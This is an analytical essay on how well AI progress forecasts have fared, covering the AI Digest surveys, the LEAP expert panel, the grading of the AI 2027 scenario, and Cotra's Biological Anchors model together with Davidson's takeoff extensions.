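About a third of those who answered each question also gave an 80% interval. Averaged over the five benchmarks, revenue and public attention, 77% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. So respondents judged their uncertainty about test scores reasonably well but were too confident about revenue.

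### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated the exercise with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026) invited people to predict benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, and most of its questions are about the end of the year.

One question has a matching prediction market on Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*. In March, traders gave a 53% chance that the fitted doubling time at the end of the year would be under four months, and a 5% chance that it would be over seven months, the doubling time in METR's original trend.

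Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her own forecasts in January and assessed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). For each of five fields, she named one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one to which she gave a 20% chance.

| Field | Task given 80% | By 13 August | Task given 20% | By 13 August |
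|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's first 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
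| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Arguable |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

The ten results alone give weaker support for that figure. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if successes arrived evenly. The actual count by then was between two and five, depending on how the three doubtful cases are judged. She also left much of the checking to two AI models and noted that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. In January, several people whose judgement she respects had told her that her forecasts were too bold.

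Her numerical forecasts more clearly seem too low. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which seemed too low to her by early March. Her median for the same three companies' combined annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion. In August, Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. If those reports are right, two of the companies together had almost reached her forecast for all three, four months early.

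### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Respondents to AI Digest's surveys are self-selected. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, built a more carefully selected group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also answer its questions.

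The project is due to run for three years. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the monthly surveys. Repeating them lets the institute track how people change their minds. The institute also hopes to learn what the most accurate forecasters believe about questions whose answers nobody can check yet.

The wording of a question about possible futures has already led to a reporting error. The question asked panelists to predict what the panel itself would later conclude, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported their answers as ordinary probabilities. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report after readers objected.

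In a survey held in November and December 2025, experts predicted the best score an AI model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

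That score is for problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the site keeps replacing its problems. Models might do worse on the 2026 sets if those are harder. But under the institute's rules, the question will resolve at 33% or higher whatever happens later, so the 2026 forecast is certain to be too low.

The size of the error is much less certain because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one (7%). GPT-5.2 later solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and the chance that at least one model does so by luck is higher when many take the test. The reader also noted that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI systems.

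### The panel's time-horizon forecast

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon began to look too low even sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours.

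On a logarithmic scale, that was 89% of the growth the experts expected over more than eight months. But METR had evaluated the model in March, so the figure panelists received was already out of date, much like the revenue figure in the AI Digest survey. Some of their apparent underestimate of progress therefore came from not knowing about progress that had already happened.

The old figure doesn't explain everything. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, a pace that Manifold's traders had thought unlikely in March, though the comparison is loose because their question concerned a fitted trend. The experts expected much slower growth in later years. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, which implies only 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours in four years, or more than three years per doubling. The superforecasters said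 2028 and the public 2037. If the horizon doubled every four months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

Panelists have raised some of their expectations. The institute asked them in mid-2025, and again in this survey, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers barely changed, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

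LEAP has also asked when AI would outdo superforecasters at forecasting, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the difference was too small to detect statistically, which is a lower bar than beating the humans. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had written that such systems couldn't compete with the best people.

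### AI 2027 and its pace

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors made much bolder predictions in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. It describes in steps of a few months how AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and become far more capable than people during 2027.

*AI 2027* describes a future that not all of its authors considered the most likely. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In a comment on the essay *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of the authors gave a roughly 80% chance that events would move more slowly than in the scenario.

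Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For a single quantity, the idea is roughly:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took to reach it

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The rise took about six months instead of the scenario's two to three, which the authors scored as 44% of the predicted pace.

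The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The authors grouped 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors reasonably preferred the category average, which gives them a lower score, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what models will be able to do with it.

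The result also depended on which version of their forecast they used. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

The strangest score was 17%, for uplift, the forecasters' term for how much AI speeds up AI research. Since 2025, the authors have lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. To use invented numbers, suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.3× to 1.6× over some period, then decided that uplift had started at 1.05× and reached 1.35×. Uplift would have risen by the predicted 0.30, but measured from the original starting point of 1.3×, it would have gained only 0.05, a pace of 17%.

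In a discussion of the grading on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo made the same point, that the slope was about as expected but the whole line was lower. The blog's author had argued that uplift matters most, because the scenario's explosive growth depends on AI speeding up its own development. If so, the most important mark is also the least reliable, since estimates of the speed-up for programmers range from 1.04× at the low end of a METR study to 4× in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

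### The revised grade

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the group's estimate to between 70% and 90% in August 2026, partly in response to events. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Lifland said on Second Thoughts that company revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations had caught up with it.

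But the group also changed the list of predictions. It dropped those about benchmarks in mid-2025, which included one of its worst misses. In the scenario, the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by then, but the best real score was 74.5%. The group also dropped older predictions about computing, many of which had been accurate, and began grading public and internal uplift separately. We therefore can't tell from the two grades how much progress sped up between February and August.

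The authors have been open about these choices, and they published the individual predictions so that others can recalculate the score. Self-grading is still a weakness because they made so many of the choices themselves. An outside grader using the same predictions could reasonably have reported anything from 58% to 84% in February. Lifland also decided how the questions in the 2025 AI Digest survey resolved and how to score them, though he kept himself anonymous on its leaderboard.

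A single pace also poorly describes predicted developments that haven't begun. In the scenario, China's government was merging the country's AI projects and giving high priority to acquiring chips by mid-2026, but the authors see no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about public concern, which they expected to grow much more than polls show. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated this growth.

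A reader of the blog Second Thoughts raised a deeper objection. AI 2027 predicts fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an explosion, and being right about the first part doesn't imply being right about the second. The blog's author likewise thought that people who expect an explosion and people who don't would make similar predictions until AI becomes very powerful. Lifland disagreed and expected useful evidence before then, though he accepted that it would need careful interpretation.

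### The same year against different forecasts

The LEAP panel and AI 2027 can be compared directly because both have a figure for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo give about three working weeks, or 120 hours, for a trajectory at the scenario's speed. The Mythos result in the table assumes that the horizon has doubled every four months since 8 May.

| Source of the figure | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
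|---|---|
| LEAP, public | 3 hours |
| LEAP, experts | 3.4 hours |
| LEAP, superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Mythos result, extended | 12 hours |
| AI 2027's speed | 120 hours |

If that extension is about right, the horizon at the end of the year will be 3.5 times as long as the median expert expected and a tenth as long as the scenario requires. METR's tasks are too short to confirm a figure like 12 hours, but the two forecasts are so far apart that the horizon would still fall between them even if the measurement error were large.

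The table also shows why the scenario's accuracy for 2025 is weak evidence of its accuracy for 2026. Time horizons were on schedule for one version of the scenario at the end of 2025, but that version's curve steepens afterwards. To reach 120 hours from the Mythos result by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks.

However, forecasters who expected rapid progress did not always overestimate it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the team behind the AI 2027 scenario had expected. Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, ranked 16th and 41st of 413 in the 2025 survey, according to Lifland. They did better than most on Cybench and public concern, and worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. Across the survey, people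 who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later.

The accuracy of revenue forecasts doesn't divide simply between cautious and bold forecasters either. The AI Digest respondents expected about half of actual 2025 revenue, and AI 2027 was only slightly low for OpenAI. A scorecard of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* found that its revenue figure was too high. The essay had sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year, but the highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. Reported sales have risen a lot since then, so that finding may change.

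Epoch AI's reviewer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The reviewer largely agrees, but thinks revenue might be an exception because even a very bullish group underestimated it. Second Thoughts describes the same revenue as extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low for models as capable as the benchmarks imply. It suggests that businesses have trouble putting the models to work or that the tests miss some of the models' weaknesses.

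## Long-range models and surveys of when advanced AI arrives

Forecasts of test scores and revenue can be checked within a year or two, but it is too early to check forecasts of when AI will be able to do most or all of the work people do. The best-known models, however, calculate that date from inputs for which we already have data, such as budgets and algorithmic efficiency, so we can check which inputs were wrong and how much each error affected the predicted date.

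### Cotra's model

Cotra finished her model, known as Biological Anchors, in July 2020, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-3. It estimates when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, in four steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that figure each year as methods improve.
3. Estimate how much compute a developer could afford each year, from the price of computing and the willingness to spend.
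4. Find the year in which the affordable amount first exceeds the amount needed.

The first step is the hardest, because nobody has trained such a system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) started from the human brain. She guessed that a transformative model would use about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed thought, ten times her central estimate for the brain. To estimate the number of parameters, she assumed that the model would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second, for example, and very skilled people react in about a tenth of a second. Her estimate was roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

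She then calculated the compute needed for training roughly like this:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per round of feedback × number of rounds

The middle term, which she called the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. If a model needed 3 × 10¹³ rounds of acting and getting feedback (an invented figure), training would take about 10³¹ FLOP with 30-second rounds and about 10³⁷ FLOP with year-long rounds.

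Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She thought short horizons would be enough for customer service or routine programming, but that a transformative system might need abilities that evolution shaped over lifetimes of many years.

She therefore used three versions of this calculation, with short, medium and long horizons, and added three other anchors. The first starts from the computing a brain does while a person grows up, and the second from all the computing that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. The third assumes that a model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. For each anchor, she also estimated how fast better methods would reduce the compute needed, and the most compute they could ever save.

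| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Halving time | Most that better methods could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | About 100× |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | About 100× |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | About 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | About 1,000× |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | About 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | About 100,000× |

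In a simplified calculation with the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement halves ten times and reaches its floor of about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2040. Cotra thought a company might by then spend $100 billion on computing for one training run. At that budget, each dollar has to buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 3,000 times her figure for 2020. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches that level in about 2049.

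The full model assigns some probability to each of the anchors. The writer Scott Alexander's first review, *Biological Anchors*, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median at the time was about 2050. The model estimates when someone could afford to train such a system, but building it could take longer.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* extends the growth of training compute without counting gains in efficiency. On that projection, the largest training run passes the lowest of the six anchors around August 2030, three by 2050 and all six by 2080. The projection for 2025 was about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below even the low estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run at the end of that year.

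### Her revision, and AI that speeds up its own development

In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, mainly because she had lowered her threshold for what counted. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She also thought this kind of work could be learned over shorter horizons.

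She attributed some of the change to benchmark scores rising faster than forecasters expected and to computing being cheaper than she had assumed, but most of it to further thought and conversation. Much of the ten-year move therefore came from her changing her mind about what transformative AI requires, rather than from AI improving faster than she expected.

One reader pointed out that Cotra's new probabilities rose by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only 1 point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that companies were increasing their spending very quickly from a low base and could not do so for decades, so if the boom ended without transformative AI, progress would then be slower. A commenter agreed that growth would slow eventually, but said such a sharp drop made sense only for someone fairly sure that the slowdown would come around 2040.

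Tom Davidson extended the model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked. Cotra had assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve at steady rates. In Davidson's version, they improve faster when people spend more on research, and AI does a growing share of that research before it can do every task.

The second change creates a feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research and so speeds up progress further. Davidson guessed that by the time AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, it might also do 20% of the tasks in AI research and speed up progress there by a factor of about 1.3. If it did 40% of them, the factor might be 1.8. These figures are slightly higher than the 1.25 and 1.67 that would result if AI only freed researchers to spend all their time on the remaining tasks.

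Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. According to Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected the step from one to the other to take about three years. He gave a 10% chance that it would take less than three months and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander reports that the feedback loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. He adds that AI has barely begun to speed up its own development, so the loop can't explain why progress since 2020 has been faster than the model predicted.

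### The re-estimate with Epoch AI's figures

Alexander's explanation is that Cotra and Davidson underestimated the growth of effective compute. He relies on a 2025 revision of Davidson's model, *Takeoff speeds update*, which he credits to John Crox. The two works give somewhat different figures for the same comparison:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6× | 10.7× |
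| *Takeoff speeds update* | About 2.5× | About 12× |

The measured figures differ only in how fast training compute grew. Both use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Alexander multiplies this by compute growth of 3.6× a year, while the update uses about 4×, the low end of Epoch AI's range of 4× to 5×. The update also splits compute growth into spending, which rises about 2.5× a year, and hardware, which becomes 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year. Together these give growth of 3.4× to 4× a year, so Alexander's figure fits the components at least as well.

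The expected figures are harder to reconcile. The update's 2.5× describes the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model, while Alexander combines Cotra's and Davidson's expectations. (His 3.6× for expected effective compute also happens to equal his figure for the measured growth of training compute alone, which makes the two easy to confuse.)

*Takeoff speeds update* describes AI as scaling five times faster than Davidson's model had assumed. That figure comes from dividing the actual yearly growth, 12-fold, by the assumed 2.5-fold, which gives about 5. But a quantity growing 12-fold a year reaches any given level in 37% of the time needed at 2.5-fold, so on a logarithmic scale the growth was 2.7 times as fast. Using Alexander's figures, it was 1.9 times as fast.

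Each input's share of the growth differs from its share of the forecasting error. The table below shows both, calculated with logarithms. Both models assumed a 1.3× yearly efficiency gain, so the expected growth in compute is the expected total divided by 1.3.

| | Expected | Measured | Share of growth | Share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander: compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 54% | 24% |
| Alexander: efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× | 46% | 76% |
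| Update: compute | 1.9× | 4× | 56% | 47% |
| Update: efficiency | 1.3× | 3× | 44% | 53% |

Efficiency accounted for more than half of the error in the expectations, even though more than half of the measured growth came from compute. Efficiency was either the one big mistake or the larger of two, depending on which account of the expectations is right. Calculated with the update's components, cheaper hardware made up only 13% to 19% of the growth.

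The threefold efficiency gain used in the table is also uncertain. It comes from the study of text prediction by Ho and colleagues, and other methods give both lower and higher figures. If the true gain were 1.6× a year, efficiency would account for less than half of the error in both versions.

### How Cotra arrived at 30% a year

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her other evidence. Commercial programs for a standard set of optimisation problems doubled in speed every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, and a colleague summarised an older study of six fields as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

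She then lengthened these halving times because a transformative system differs from a narrow benchmark, but this explains only part of her error. Keeping the 16-month halving time, a gain of 1.7× a year, would have closed about 30% of the gap between 1.3× and 3× on a log scale. The rest comes from using progress in image recognition to estimate progress in language models. Alexander attributes this part of the error to AlexNet being an easy target, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while progress on harder tasks can be ten times as fast.

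### Whether one wrong input explains the late date

Alexander concludes that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to the dates people in the field now expect. The simplified medium-horizon calculation can test this. The first row below repeats the earlier calculation. The others change one or two inputs and assume that affordable compute otherwise grows steadily along Cotra's path from 2025 to 2040.

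| Change | Date | Cost of the run at Cotra's prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2049 | $100 billion |
| Efficiency grows 3× a year, up to Cotra's limit | 2049 | $100 billion |
| Efficiency grows 3× a year without limit | 2032 | $10 billion |
| Compute grows 3.6× a year from 2025 | 2035 | $25 trillion |
| Compute grows 3.6× and efficiency 3×, without limit | 2030 | $210 billion |

Changing only the speed of algorithmic progress makes no difference to this anchor. Better methods use up the whole thousandfold saving by 2026 instead of 2040, and developers still have to wait for cheaper computing. To bring the date forward to 2032, we have to remove the limit too, and efficiency then has to improve about 900,000-fold from 2020. The record so far can't tell us whether that is possible, because six years of threefold gains multiply to 729, still inside the limit. (For the two lowest anchors, the same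 gains would have passed the limit of about 100 in 2024.)

Faster growth in compute also moves the date much earlier, but spending limits that growth. A $25 trillion training run is unaffordable, and even if computing were ten times cheaper than Cotra assumed, the run would cost $2.5 trillion. This is the best argument for Alexander's emphasis on efficiency, since better methods don't need a larger budget for every run. But his claim depends on two corrections to Cotra's view of algorithms, one of them to a limit that nobody has yet tested for this anchor.

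The update itself gives a more direct reason for doubt. Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model produces a date of 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* made two changes to reach that date, and reports their effects separately:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and efficiency | Late 2034 |
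| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The headline figure of 2030 is an average over several scenarios, with dates from 2026 to 2035. Using Epoch AI's growth rates brings the date forward by five or six years. Cutting the compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP brings it forward by more, about eight years.

The cut rests on the analyst's estimate that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from 2.5% takes somewhat less, which puts full automation at 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. The analyst concedes that the 2.5% figure is hard to ground empirically. The evidence for it is suggestive at best, and includes tests in which models matched what human researchers achieved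 in about four hours, and interviews with researchers who disagreed about how soon AI would do much of their work.

In Davidson's model, even the faster growth in efficiency requires a bold assumption about research effort. Each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so for efficiency to triple every year, research effort has to grow about 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). The original setting was growth of 18% a year.

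None of these forecasts has yet been tested against an outcome. Alexander judges Cotra's date wrong, and finds 2030 plausible, by comparing both with what people in the field now believe. The models' inputs have been measured, but the arrival date can only be compared with newer opinions, some of them held by people who have used the same models. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, the 2020 model's central estimate of about 2050 will look poor, but the model assigned that outcome a probability of roughly 10%.

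The update's boldest scenario puts full automation at the end of 2026, so it will be the first that can be checked. Full automation by then now looks very unlikely, because the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff in November.

### The argument over the compute requirement

Several critics attacked the first step of Cotra's model long before anyone could check the growth rates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that we can learn very little from the brain's computing about what a quite different machine would need. He also expected researchers to find new methods well before the 2050s if existing ones were going to take that long. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of this criticism addressed assumptions the model didn't make. The blogger nostalgebraist thought the result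 depended mainly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper for decades.

The evolution anchor is the easiest to mock because more than 90% of its computing comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Critics think this shows that the estimate has nothing to do with how hard it is to build intelligence. They argue that if the method can produce one meaningless estimate, we should doubt its mid-range estimates too.

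*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that the strange anchors have little effect on the model's estimates. The highest and lowest largely cancel out, leaving the average near the most plausible case, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Using that case alone gives nearly the same estimates. Alexander adds that the gap from GPT-3 to such a system is about twelve orders of magnitude (powers of ten), so an error of a few orders matters less than an error in the growth rate, which compounds.

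How much it matters depends on that growth rate:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cover 12 orders of magnitude | Time added by 3 more |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6× | 22 years | 5.4 years |
| 10.7× | 12 years | 2.9 years |

At recent rates, making the compute requirement a thousand times larger would delay the date by only three years, which supports Alexander. But Cotra's medians for the three horizon lengths span seven orders of magnitude, a range that would take almost seven years to cover at the fast rate and nearly 13 at the slow one. The fast rate also can't last, because by the update's estimate compute can keep growing at its present pace only until about 2030, when the data centres for one company's models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the requirement is near the top of the range, most of the growth needed to reach it will have to happen at a slower pace.

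The fact that the extreme anchors cancel out also shows only that the average is close to the middle anchor. If the middle anchor is itself wrong by a factor of several thousand, as the update assumes Davidson's central figure is, removing the extreme anchors won't reveal the error.

*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* raises the question of what the anchors represent, which determines the right way to combine them. Suppose one anchor points to 10³¹ FLOP and another to 10³⁷, each with the same uncertainty. If both are noisy measurements of one quantity, the best estimate is halfway between, at 10³⁴, and is more certain than either. If they are rival theories and only one is right, the answer is probably near 10³¹ or 10³⁷, and 10³⁴ is the least likely of the three. Cotra treated the anchors as rival theories and gave each its own probability. This preserves the uncertainty but makes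 the median depend on how much she believed each theory.

Cotra's model leaves a lot of room for judgement. Kokotajlo has recalled changing each parameter in her spreadsheet to what he thought correct and getting a median of about 2030. One critic asked what the model adds if a person can get either 2030 or 2050 out of it, and suspected that people start with a date and look for parameters that produce it. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people generally do fit models to their intuitions. Alexander doubts that Cotra chose her efficiency figure this way, because hardly any other evidence on algorithmic progress existed in 2020.

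Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, made a more technical criticism that has held up well. Cotra used single values rather than ranges for how fast prices fell and efficiency grew, so her model had too little uncertainty about early dates. A range of 1.3× to 3× a year for efficiency growth, together with a range for its limit, would have put much more probability on the 2030s without anyone having to know which value was right.

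Yudkowsky's prediction about new methods is still disputed. Alexander thinks no change since 2020 has been large enough to break the forecasting model. Others point to the reasoning models of 2024, which improved by using more compute while answering, which isn't counted in a forecast based on training compute. GPT-5 seems to have used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Both views are consistent with a speed-up in 2024 that left most of the old trends intact.

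In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found but still considered the method useful for setting rough limits on the date. On that reading, a median near 2050 was not meant as a precise prediction. But the limits were useful only if the computing power needed for advanced AI was unlikely to be far outside the range of the anchors.

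### What a revised date can tell us

Forecasters sometimes move a date earlier because AI has beaten expectations, but the earlier date alone is not enough to show this.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. She thinks next year's evidence will either raise this to 60% or lower it to 40%, and that the rise is four times as likely. Her expected probability next year is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, so she should say 56% today. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the possible revisions average to zero, and nobody should be able to profit by betting on which way her forecast will move.

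This rule applies to the average revision, so frequent small revisions in one direction can balance a rare large one in the other. Her forecast might have a 90% chance of falling from 50% to 48% and a 10% chance of rising to 68%. Several small moves in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they seem.

Median forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI also tend to move later as years pass without it. Someone who thinks that each year brings a 5% chance of arrival always has a median 13.5 years away. Her median is about 2043 in 2030, and if AI still hasn't arrived by 2040, her median is then about 2053, although she has learned nothing except that it hasn't arrived. If a forecaster's median date instead stays the same for several years, it is earlier than this drift alone would have made it.

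Cotra said that forecasters can be tempted to revise in small steps, because a large change makes people doubt that they were reasonable before. This can make their revisions predictable. She thought it might have kept her 2022 revision too small. She also felt pressure in the other direction, because most people she knew expected AI soon and many had built their careers on that expectation.

The published revisions have gone in both directions:

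- AI Impacts, which surveys machine-learning researchers, reported a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and later 2042. The survey before those had given about 2060.
- Lifland, one of the authors of AI 2027, had a median for general AI of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 that July, after corrections to the group's model.
- Forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI later between 2025 and 2026.
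- The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, moved its dates slightly earlier in 2026 and said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

The surveys fit the view that researchers had underestimated progress. The mixed record since 2025 doesn't show that forecasters who follow AI closely still underestimate it. These forecasters read one another's work and respond to the same new models, so when several revise their forecasts at once, the revisions are weaker evidence than they seem.

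Some of the changes in forecast dates come from differences in the questions. The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, which could happen many years before AI can do every job. Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's work, *Forecasting transformative AI*, instead uses AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Even small differences in wording can matter a lot. In the AI Impacts survey that gave 2047 for AI able to do every task, the median for AI able to automate every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. Each new survey also reaches different people, so a shift of a few years may reflect who answered.

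In 2026, the experts on the LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. Cotra had given the same year in 2020, but the match doesn't mean that six years of progress left expectations unchanged, because the panel's standard is demanding and its date is conditional. The panel's median probability that such AI arrives before 2100 is 80%, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050, so the overall chance reaches 50% some time after 2050.
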